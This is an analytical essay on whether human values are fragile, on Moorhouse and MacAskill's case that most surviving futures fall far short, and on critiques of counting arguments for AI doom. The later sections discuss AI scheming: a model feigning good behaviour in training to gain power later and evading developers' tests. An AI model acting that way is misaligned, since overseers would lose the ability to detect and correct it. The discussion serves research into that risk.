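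A commenter on *On the fragility of values* goes further and argues that only processes can be fragile. Most people who try to memorise a 12-digit phone number and then write it down will get it wrong, but they will nearly always get the same number right if they write down each digit as they hear it and someone points out their mistakes. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he is worried about a case in which the first mistake removes any chance of correction.

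Much of this disagreement arises because people don't specify what changes and what stays fixed. One reviewer of Grace's argument observed that fragility is a measure of sensitivity. It describes how much worse the outcome gets when something specific changes, such as a deleted value, a changed weight or a different set of training examples, and everything else stays the same. Two people can agree about human values, yet one may call them fragile because they imagine a single AI maximising a fixed goal, while the other may call them robust because they imagine many AI systems under continuing supervision. "Slightly different" is ambiguous in the same way as "most designs", because two sets of values can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

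### Whether people would pass the same test

Carlsmith's main worry about extremal Goodhart is that the argument applies to humans as well as machines. Some of his friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience forever, or to live in an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, could be satisfied with an empty universe. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of bliss to produce. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after a book had slightly changed their minds.

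Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. One way to avoid the conclusion is to argue that people's values would converge if they reflected enough, but he calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Another is to deny that every small difference in values matters. Many disagreements between people are about how much weight to give to values they share, such as freedom and equality, and the two-goods example suggests that getting these weights wrong can lose little value. The friends who would accept an experience machine are a harder case, because their values leave out something that Yudkowsky considers essential.

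The argument for fragility needs a rule for which differences in values are fatal. Without one, it implies that the values of nearly all humans are fatally wrong, as well as those of machines.

### Mixed goals and shared power

An AI might care about human values only a little, alongside other goals. In the table above, an optimiser that gives *b* a weight of just 0.01 still keeps 20 per cent of the value. But a small weight isn't enough by itself. An optimiser that maximises 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*, without the logarithms, gains more from each unit of *a* than from each unit of *b*, so it makes 100 units of *a* and none of *b*. Mixed goals preserve value when the optimiser gains less from each extra unit of the good it weights most. For example, an AI that wanted at least one paperclip and also wanted people to flourish would take almost nothing from people.

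Power might also remain divided among many agents, none of whom has exactly the right values. Carlsmith says people often expect this to make the future safer, but he hasn't found a convincing reason why it would. If a thousand AI systems divide up the universe and each maximises a different kind of office supply, the result is no better than if a single system had filled it with paperclips. The systems might also bargain until they act like a single agent with a blend of their goals, which could still leave out something essential.

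The example with two goods suggests when sharing power would help. If ten agents have equal resources, and nine want only *a* while one wants only *b*, together they make 90 of *a* and 10 of *b*. That outcome is worth 30, though any one of them in sole charge would have produced an outcome worth 0. If none of the ten wants *b*, the value is 0 however evenly they share power. Sharing power also helps only with goods that different agents can supply separately. Consciousness in one galaxy and novelty in another don't make a life worth living in either, so for the values in Yudkowsky's examples, at least some of the agents would have to want the whole combination.

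## The view that most surviving futures fall far short

A future could lose most of its value without any AI pursuing the wrong goal. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that humanity could survive, become enormously rich and give almost everyone what they want, yet still achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might go after very advanced AI arrives.

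Their essay belongs to a series that asks whether people who care about the long-term future should work on survival or on what comes after it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, illustrates the choice with numbers close to his own estimates. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and futures in which it survives are worth on average 10 per cent of the best feasible future. Removing every threat to survival would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, an expected gain of 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add the missing 90 per cent in 80 per cent of cases, an expected gain of 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. This result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If surviving futures were already worth 90 per cent of the best, removing the threats would gain 18 per cent and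 improving the futures only 8 per cent, so survival would matter more.

### How the scale works

A *best feasible future* is one at the 99.99th percentile of how good the future might be. A *eutopia* has at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50 per cent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages with gambles. Extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. Any other future better than extinction scores *p* if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Saying that a wonderful future falls short of mostly great therefore means that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and that someone could think the gamble better but still think it wrong to take such a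 risk on other people's behalf.

A future that scores low on this scale need not be bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse warns that a future worth 0.00001 of the best can sound barren even though it might contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far.

The essay also has a measure, which Yudkowsky's map of possible minds lacked. It weights each future by how likely it would be if humanity survived and people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those are. A moral view is *fussy* if the futures it rates as mostly great have very little of this weight (the essay suggests less than 1 per cent), and *easygoing* if they have a lot. Because the measure leaves out any greater effort to reach the best outcomes, a fussy view doesn't by itself imply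 that a mostly-great future is unlikely.

### What could be wrong with a future everyone likes

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have stopped, nature has recovered, science advances safely, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Many people would consider this about as good as things could get. In their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly aim to show how it could still lack most of the achievable value.

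Serious moral flaws in a society have often been hard for its members to see. For most of the time since farming began, people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment, and even the victims didn't always think these were wrong. People with very different moral views also think something is badly wrong today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, while people who think distant strangers matter as much as neighbours point to the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

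A common-sense utopia might go wrong by having the wrong population size. On the *total view*, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a *critical-level view*, a fixed positive amount, the critical level, is first subtracted from each person's wellbeing, so lives below that level reduce the total. Suppose the same resources could support either 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 10 each or 10,000 people with a wellbeing of 2 each. On the total view, the small population is worth 10,000 and the large one 20,000. With a critical level of 3, the small population is worth 7,000 and the large one minus 10,000. The people in either population might have no complaints, so nothing would prompt them to notice the mistake.

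Digital minds might come to vastly outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they own software today, the minds may have much worse lives than they could have had, or the ownership itself may be wrong. If digital minds get full voting rights instead, they may soon control society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values.

Differences between theories of wellbeing would also matter more than they do now. Hedonists think that only conscious experience makes a life go well, others add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and a third group thinks that a life goes well when people get what they want. Today they can all agree on giving people money, education and health care. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings might build the blissful brains of Yudkowsky's example, which hedonists would welcome and nearly everyone else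 would consider a waste. If hedonists are right, a future full of achievement and friendship could be just as wasteful.

The settlement of space could make such mistakes permanent, since the first wave of settlers might claim almost all the resources that anyone will ever reach. If whoever arrives first can keep them, a few owners could control most of the universe. Dividing the resources equally might give a large part to people who would squander it. Some environmentalists would want most of the universe left untouched, which on other views would lose nearly all of its potential value.

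The essay lists many more possible errors, but the length of the list is weak evidence that most futures fall far short, because no single moral view implies that all the listed items are errors. A hedonist won't mind if everyone in the future is identical, and giving digital minds too many rights and giving them too few can't both be the mistake. The argument depends on how many separate questions are decisive under the correct moral view and how likely people are to get each one wrong, but Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate neither.

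### Five factors multiplied together

They use a toy model to show how one flaw could outweigh many successes. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. This resembles the *p*ⁿ formula, except that each condition can be partly met.

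With five factors that each average 0.5, the expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A score of only 0.034 puts a future in the top quarter, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say how many futures in the model would be mostly great. The last column of the table gives that share, counting a future as mostly great if it reaches half of the 99.9th percentile. The share is calculated directly from the assumptions. Neither it nor the variants below the top row come from the essay.

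| How value depends on five factors | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Share mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, factors independent | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Product, factors always equal | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Product, best of three tries at each factor | 0.24 | 0.78 | 16% |
| Product, best of ten tries at each factor | 0.62 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Average, factors independent | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

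The top row supports the essay's view. The support would be stronger under the official definition of a best feasible future, which uses the 99.99th percentile. In the model, that percentile is 0.64, and only 0.6 per cent of futures reach half that value.

The other rows show how much the result depends on the assumptions. If the factors always move together, perhaps because a society's wisdom affects how well it does on most of them, mostly-great futures are eight times as common. Mean value rises more than fivefold, even though the average for each factor stays the same. If value is the average of the factors, most futures are mostly great, because success on one factor can make up for failure on another.

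There is also no particular reason to think that a society's performance on a moral question is like one random draw between 0 and 1. If the model still multiplied the same five factors but let the society try each question three times and keep the best result, 16 per cent of futures would be mostly great. With ten tries, 88 per cent would be.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication by noting that personal wealth is distributed roughly as if several factors multiplied together. They also think that someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to the median than to that of the people with the best lives. That seems right, and it counts against a simple average. But it doesn't show that a very low score on one factor makes a life nearly worthless, as it would in the model. Many real cases probably lie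 between a product and an average.

The essay's model mainly shows that eutopia is rare, although the essay calls it "fragile". A future that scores 0.95 on all five factors is worth 0.77. If one factor slips to 0.90, the value falls only to 0.73. If one factor collapses to 0.1, the value falls to 0.08. In the model, a society that reached a great future could survive small moral mistakes, though not a very large one.

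### Which moral views are fussy

The toy model assumes a formula for value, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also work through the main kinds of moral view to see which would be easygoing. They consider only views that can rank every pair of prospects and satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which lets them put a number on each future. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover views on which some futures can't be compared.

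On an *unbounded linear* view, such as classical utilitarianism, twice as many resources used equally well produce twice as much value, without limit. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. How a civilisation uses its galaxies also matters, because the best use of a galaxy may be far better than almost any other. Suppose it is ten times as good as the next best. A civilisation that put 40 per cent of its galaxies to the best use and the rest to the next best would get 46 per cent of the maximum, which falls short of mostly great.

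The evidence for such large differences is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, but they suspect him of exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But even without these differences, the point about size would still make linear views fussy.

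Many people find linear views fanatical. On such a view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. One response is that value has an upper limit, so each addition counts for less as the total approaches it. Whether this makes a view easygoing depends on what the limit applies to.

If the diminishing returns apply to the value of the whole universe, the view is still almost linear in practice, and just as fussy. The universe may be vast, perhaps infinite, and may contain many other civilisations, in which case humanity could add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, a curve is almost a straight line. An extra pound is worth less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but to the millionaire the hundredth extra pound is worth almost exactly as much as the first. This argument assumes that there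 is a lot of value elsewhere, and nobody knows whether there is.

The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. If the limit is low enough that a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to it, the goods in a large civilisation will easily come close to it. One way to account for the bads is to add up goods and bads separately, apply a limit to each total, and then combine them. Suppose goods and bads count equally and a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach, but one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. That is one star system's worth of bads. It counts for minus 0.5, just as one star system's worth of goods counts for 0.5, so the future as a whole is worth no more than half of the maximum. For comparison, the world's wealth today is about $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is four millionths of a cent. If bads count for more than goods,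 or have no limit, an even smaller share of bads is enough to lower the future's value by this much.

This result applies to enormous civilisations but not to modest ones, because the loss of value depends on the total amount of bads rather than their share. Suppose each additional star system devoted to goods closes half the remaining gap to the maximum value, and bads approach their own limit in the same way. A civilisation of only five star systems, with 1 per cent of its resources producing bads, would then be worth about 93 per cent of the maximum. If bads counted ten times as much as goods, it would still be worth over 60 per cent. So on this view a modest civilisation could reach eutopia fairly easily. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that wide settlement of space is likely if humanity survives, and eutopia is hard to reach because of that assumption.

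The remaining method is to subtract bads from goods first and apply the limit to the result. This produces an easygoing view, since a large civilisation can contain many bads and still have plenty of net good. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject it as implausible. Suppose galaxies of goods exactly offset a million galaxies of bads, making a future no better than extinction. On this view, adding a common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly-great. They also object that, unless there is a limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, which may make extinction preferable. Both implications are unattractive, but so is preferring a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, as the linear view requires, and people will differ about which is worse.

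Most kinds of view on this list are fussy, but that doesn't make the correct view likely to be fussy, because some may deserve much more confidence than others. In the essay's example, someone finds three views equally plausible, one unbounded and two bounded. A common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded one, for an average of 0.53, which is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this average is misleading because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. If it did, someone who learned that the reachable universe was a billion times larger than she had thought would have to give the unbounded view a billionth of its former weight in ordinary choices, which seems absurd. The methods they prefer give the unbounded view more influence. But they call comparisons between views "very thorny", and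 someone confident in a low limit on value has good reason to remain easygoing.

### Whether people would aim for the target

Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers looked for the ones that can. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this example in the companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, to argue that we are not necessarily likely to miss a target just because it is small. Few genomes code for working wings either, but flight evolved more than once.

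A mostly-great future would come about most directly if most people with power discovered what is best and wanted to bring it about. The essay argues that this is unlikely. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may break down once technology lets everyone pursue what they value for its own sake. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

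They also argue from the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, these may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there aren't, there is no reason for people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to reach exactly the same moral views.

The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection doesn't lead people in a common direction. If some arguments are better than others, people may come to agree as they think, as mathematicians often do. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people should act mainly on the assumption that many humans, AIs and aliens would converge under good conditions, partly because their efforts could achieve the most if it is true.

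Greater wealth might help, since people who have everything they want for themselves may spend the rest on others. But billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as the desire to own more galaxies than a rival.

The authors think the most likely route is trade between a minority who want what is best and everyone else. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a few total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get the other galaxies, each side gets almost everything it wants. The utilitarians give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. The minority could perhaps be as small as one person in a million, provided it could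 bargain.

Trade works much less well between two groups that each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. They could gain if some compromise served both, such as minds that are blissful and wise. But if each group's ideal is very specific, neither may gain much compared with dividing the galaxies.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources go into carrying out such threats. If goods and bads count equally, the future loses about 2 per cent of its value. If bads count 100 times as much, they outweigh all the goods produced with the other 99 per cent, and the future is worse than extinction. Trade could also fail if a small group seized power and nobody in it had the right values, or if a majority banned what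 a minority valued most.

Trade can make people better off even when nobody is aiming for a good future, but the people who gain are the ones who take part. Adam Smith's butcher and baker feed the town by pursuing their own interests, and similar behavior has made the world much richer. Those who could have had good lives but never come to exist have nothing to trade, and people might design digital servants who never complain.

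MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. His earlier estimate was below 1 per cent, and he raised it largely because of the arguments about convergence and trade. An average of 10 per cent doesn't describe a typical future, because it is compatible with one future in ten being close to the best and the rest being worth almost nothing.

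### Whether a small target is worth aiming at

If the future's value is a product of many factors, trying to improve it may seem pointless, as a commenter argued under MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum post *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*. Whatever anyone fixes, many other factors will still be wrong, so the future will still be worth only a tiny fraction of the best one. The commenter concluded that it is better to protect the worlds in which things would otherwise go right, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship.

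MacAskill replied that the objection works for 100 factors but perhaps not for five. The toy model supports this. Perfecting one factor doubles the expected value however many there are. With five factors, the expected value rises from about 3 to 6 per cent of the maximum, which is a worthwhile gain. With 100, the gain is less than one part in 10³⁰ of the maximum. He also suggested improving all the factors together. Raising the average of each of five independent factors from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the expected value about two and a half times as high.

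He agreed with the commenter about worlds that go well because people converge on the right values, but not about worlds that go well because the correct moral view is easygoing. His reason was that comparing those worlds with the others requires a common scale for different moral views, and he and Moorhouse reject the obvious choice.

Another commenter, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, accepted that the target is small but doubted that people should aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching eutopia to sailing to a remote island. The commenter preferred to think of society as a ship already at sea, and wanted to improve the ship so that it would reliably move into better waters. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most routes to the island to fail, steady improvement might do more good along the way, even if it led to a very good future rather than the best one.

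The two sides may not differ much in practice. In the introduction to the series, MacAskill writes that people have almost no idea what the best futures would be like and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for *viatopia*, his term for a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully while keeping their options open. This is close to improving the ship. The two sides would still disagree if a society had to choose between settling permanently for a very good future and accepting some risk to keep a better one possible.

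## The view that counting possibilities settles nothing

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people can hit a small target if they aim at it. Some critics go further and argue that the size of a target is no guide to whether anyone will hit it. They can accept the earlier claims about how many universes are lethal, how many minds are alien or how many futures disappoint, but they object to forecasting from such counts. Most of them write about the goals of future AI systems, but their objection applies to any counting argument.

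### Three answers to one question

That step usually depends on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. For a die, the principle gives each face a chance of 1 in 6, which is right. The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that this success proves little, because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. Applying the principle to every angle at which a die could come to rest would give badly wrong answers, since dice almost never stand on a corner, and applying it to the two outcomes "a six" and "not a six" would give the six a chance of 1 in 2.

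The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a sharper example in 1889. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is chosen at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

One way to choose a chord is to pick both its ends at random on the circle. The triangle can be turned so that one corner sits at the first end. Its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

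Another way is to pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, and chords nearer the centre are longer. Half the points on the radius are nearer the centre than the sides are, so the answer is 1/2.

One can also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is that point. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls within half a radius of the centre. These points fill a smaller circle with a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

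These calculations are all correct, but they use different measures because each treats a different quantity as equally likely to take any value. Someone who knew how the chord would be chosen, for instance by throwing darts evenly at a round board, could tell which answer to use. Without that knowledge, we can't say whether most chords are shorter than a side. Most are if the ends or the midpoint are chosen at random, but exactly half are if a point on a radius is chosen at random.

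The choice of measure matters even more for small targets. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the chord passes very close to the centre.

| What is random | Longer than a side | Within 1/10 of a radius of the centre | Within 1/100 of a radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two ends | 1/3 | 6.4% | 0.64% |
| A point on a radius | 1/2 | 10% | 1% |
| The midpoint | 1/4 | 1% | 0.01% |

The highest answer is twice the lowest for the original question, ten times for the narrower target and a hundred times for the narrowest. Claims that good outcomes occupy a tiny share of some space are therefore especially sensitive to how that space is measured.

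### Networks that should never have learned to add

Belrose and Pope criticize an argument, taken from a report by Carlsmith, about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can later gain power and pursue other aims. The argument is that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because doing well helps it to survive and pursue that goal later. So more of the possible AIs that do well are schemers than not, and other things equal we should expect training to produce one. This is the *strict* counting argument, which Carlsmith sets out but doesn't rely on.

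Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A neural network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually until the network does well on a set of examples. A network *overfits* if it gets those examples right but fails on new ones. To succeed on new examples, a network has to compute something fairly specific, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything with them. By the parody's reasoning, there are therefore more ways to overfit, so we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

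They illustrate this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of ways to assign one of these sums to every pair, correctly or not, is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answers to all 992 problems the network trained on shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits.

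Only about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million of the remaining assignments would get more than half of the other addition problems right. Someone who treated every remaining assignment as equally likely would be practically certain that the network would fail on new problems. But Belrose and Pope report that such networks do generalise to new problems.

The same reasoning implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more functions (rules that give an answer for every input), and most of these are bad. But Belrose and Pope say that wider networks usually generalise better. Ordinary training seldom finds the bad networks, although they exist. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

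The parody is decisive against anyone who counts functions and treats them all as equally likely. It shows that this way of forecasting what training will produce can be very wrong, but it doesn't show that training produces good goals.

### Counting programs instead of functions

In the discussion below *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that a proper argument counts the ways of building each function. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. A general rule for addition takes 100 bits, and the other 900 can contain anything without affecting the answers, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs use the rule. A table of memorised answers takes 800 bits, which leaves 200 free for the program's behaviour on new problems, so only 2²⁰⁰ programs use the table. Programs that use the rule therefore outnumber those that use the table by 2⁷⁰⁰ to 1.

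As in Bertrand's paradox, the result depends on what is counted, since counting functions implies that networks will memorise, while counting programs implies that they will learn the rule. Hubinger's reply defends counting against the parody, but only by choosing a measure that favours simple rules, so the dispute becomes whether good goals are simple.

Another commenter argues that programs with arbitrary goals outnumber programs with the goal of being helpful. A program that specifies the goal of being helpful has to use some of its memory to do so, while a program that takes as its goal whatever happens to be in some part of its memory can leave that part to chance. Training on problems may not remove the programs with arbitrary goals, because a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal could see that it should give the right answers for now. The commenter accepts that this assumes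 an AI already able to scheme, and that counting would otherwise be negligible evidence of danger.

A critic of this argument doubts that counting possibilities shows anything once some are much more probable than others. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly every possible guess about its chance of heads is wrong, but the tosses make most of those wrong guesses very improbable. The true chance is very probably between 0.57 and 0.63.

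Turner, another AI researcher, makes a related criticism in a memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which draws on a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He thinks counting arguments for scheming provide roughly no evidence, because they count functions instead of a network's possible parameter settings. Repairing them would require estimating what share of those settings lead to scheming. That is much harder than counting functions, because one function can correspond to many settings, and researchers still don't understand well why training leads to some settings rather than others.

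Turner limits his conclusion to networks that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human feedback. He doesn't claim that it is easy to give AI systems good goals. He excludes systems that people deliberately train to act on their own, and he worries about people turning AI into agents and giving them large projects. Developers now train their leading models to carry out long tasks, so the memo is less reassuring about current systems than it was about those of 2024.

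### Whether goals are the right things to count

Some philosophers have tried to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. If every length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's sides are shorter than half a metre is one half. Such a cube has a volume below one eighth of a cubic metre, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is only one eighth. Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope discuss, proposes applying indifference only to the variable that explains the others. If the workers set the machine by length, that variable is length, and the probability is one half.

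This proposal could protect the argument about scheming against the parody. Some writers describe an AI as having a slot for a goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. In such an AI the goal explains the behaviour, so someone could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between functions.

Belrose and Pope reject this picture. They think an AI learns many habits that suit particular situations, and that people then describe some of these habits as pursuing a goal. An engine that could serve any goal would be wasteful, because it would have to keep information useless for its current one. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where the dots are usually flies, natural selection doesn't favor one aim over the other. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural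 selection. Belrose and Pope think the frog has no precise inner goal, and that it only had to evolve behavior that suited the situations it was likely to meet.

That account works well for a frog in its pond, but a frog that snaps at dots on a screen will go hungry. People who worry about AI are mainly concerned with situations that differ from training, such as the first time a system could seize power without being stopped. In those situations, it matters whether the system learned to pursue the equivalent of flies or of dots, whatever one calls the difference.

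Carlsmith also replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. He buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows that the ticket will get him there. Explicit goals would also explain the behaviour of an AI that plans in the same way. If such systems exist, counting their possible goals makes sense, but it still requires a measure over goals, and Huemer's restriction doesn't provide one.

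### The comparison with creationism

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the case for AI doom to an argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible proteins, argue that only a tiny share of them do anything, and conclude that a working one could never have arisen by chance. In Gyges's view, they ignore cumulative selection, the guided search that Dawkins described. He likens their argument to claiming that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs long enough to get there in one step.

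They also don't account for how alike working designs tend to be. Human hands and feet have much the same bones in slightly different arrangements, and the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96 per cent similar. A protein that is very hard to find from scratch may be easy to reach from a close relative.

Gyges finds the same two ideas in computer science. Wolpert and Macready's 1997 *no-free-lunch theorems* imply that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight, whatever rule she uses to choose them.

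Now suppose prizes always come in neighbouring pairs, so that only two arrangements are possible. The middle box contains a prize in both, but each end box contains a prize in only one. A searcher who knows the pattern can always find a prize on the first try. The theorem is still true, but it averages over arrangements that no longer occur. Gyges argues that the problems people want to solve also have patterns, which is why a method that works on one problem often works on others.

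He adds that researchers have proved that the theorems fail if simple problems are more likely than complicated ones. One standard rule halves a problem's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so a 10-bit problem has 2⁹⁰ times the weight of a 100-bit one. This explains how learning can work in an enormous space of possibilities, but it doesn't show that what an AI learns will be good for people. If Yudkowsky is right that human values are complex, a preference for simplicity might even make an AI less likely to learn them.

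Gyges argues that AI developers start with data people produced and systems they have already studied, then look for similar new systems, rather than drawing minds at random from all possible minds. He thinks Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster comes mainly from the number of possible minds. As evidence, he cites the claim in a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones, however people train it. His criticism is partly unfair, since Yudkowsky also argues that values are complex and that strong optimisation magnifies small errors. But Gyges is right that the number of possible minds can't justify such confidence by itself.

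The comparison with creationism has limits too. Biologists can refute the creationist's conclusion because working organisms exist and there is abundant evidence of how they evolved. There is no similar record of superintelligent AI systems with good goals. Natural selection also acts directly on whether organisms survive and reproduce, whereas training acts on behaviour that people or programs can score, which may not reveal an AI's goals. Gyges allows that things could go very wrong if researchers misjudge how far a step has taken them or how well they understand what they have. The comparison shows that the argument from size is invalid, but the argument's conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

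### Bob's restaurant

Carlsmith puts more weight on what he calls the *hazy* counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for an AI to end up scheming and still do well in training, so unless someone can explain why training won't select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The argument doesn't require all goals to be equally likely. Carlsmith admits it's "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that there also seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit.

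Carlsmith answered with a story about a man called Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that were all we knew, it would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. We then learn that the week before, in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, he played golf. Counting would have wrongly favoured the cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our view of the restaurant much. Likewise, he thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before seeing the evidence, and that learning that overfitting is rare doesn't make scheming unlikely.

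We can use invented numbers to work out how much the golf should matter. Suppose we initially think Bob is equally likely to choose at random from all the venues in a city or to choose at random between the three kinds of venue. The chance that he ate Chinese food is then 62 per cent. Golf was more likely if he chooses between kinds, so learning about it lowers the chance that he ate Chinese food to 46 per cent. Belrose and Pope are right that a failed count is evidence against counting elsewhere, and Carlsmith is right that the possibility remains serious.

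He also asks how critics who reject indifference would reason about a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. Most of us would give any named resident a chance of about 1 in 1,000, although nobody designed the town to work like a die. This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning is never legitimate. But there is no agreed way to count goals, or "ways" of ending up with one, as there is with residents. The hazy argument can therefore justify taking scheming seriously, but not a numerical estimate of the risk.

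To go further, Carlsmith says, critics need to identify what training does favour and show that schemers lack it. Belrose and Pope attempt this briefly. They suggest that scheming needs long chains of reasoning, which would be hard for networks to carry out. This suggestion is weaker now that many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They also suggest that networks tend towards behaviour that changes little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees an opportunity. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting a counting argument can't establish a figure that low, so their estimate depends on these further claims.

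Another reply is that overfitting looks harmless today because people have found methods that avoid it, such as stopping training early. Someone training networks without those methods would have been right to expect trouble, and nobody yet knows which methods prevent scheming. But if wider networks usually generalise better, some of the success against overfitting must come from how networks learn and not only from those methods.

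This reply is more persuasive about how people find their mistakes. An engineer can detect overfitting in an afternoon by testing a network on examples it hasn't seen. A schemer would try to pass such tests, so developers might not know that a method had failed until it was too late to try another.

### Rare among possible things, common among real ones

Defenders of counting can accept that no single measure is correct and still argue that the choice hardly matters, because AI systems with goals that are good for people make up a tiny share of the possibilities on nearly every reasonable measure. One defender imagines every possible setting of an enormous network's parameters and argues that, of the settings that would produce a superintelligence, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce a friendly one. The measure would have to include very specific information to make friendly ones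 common.

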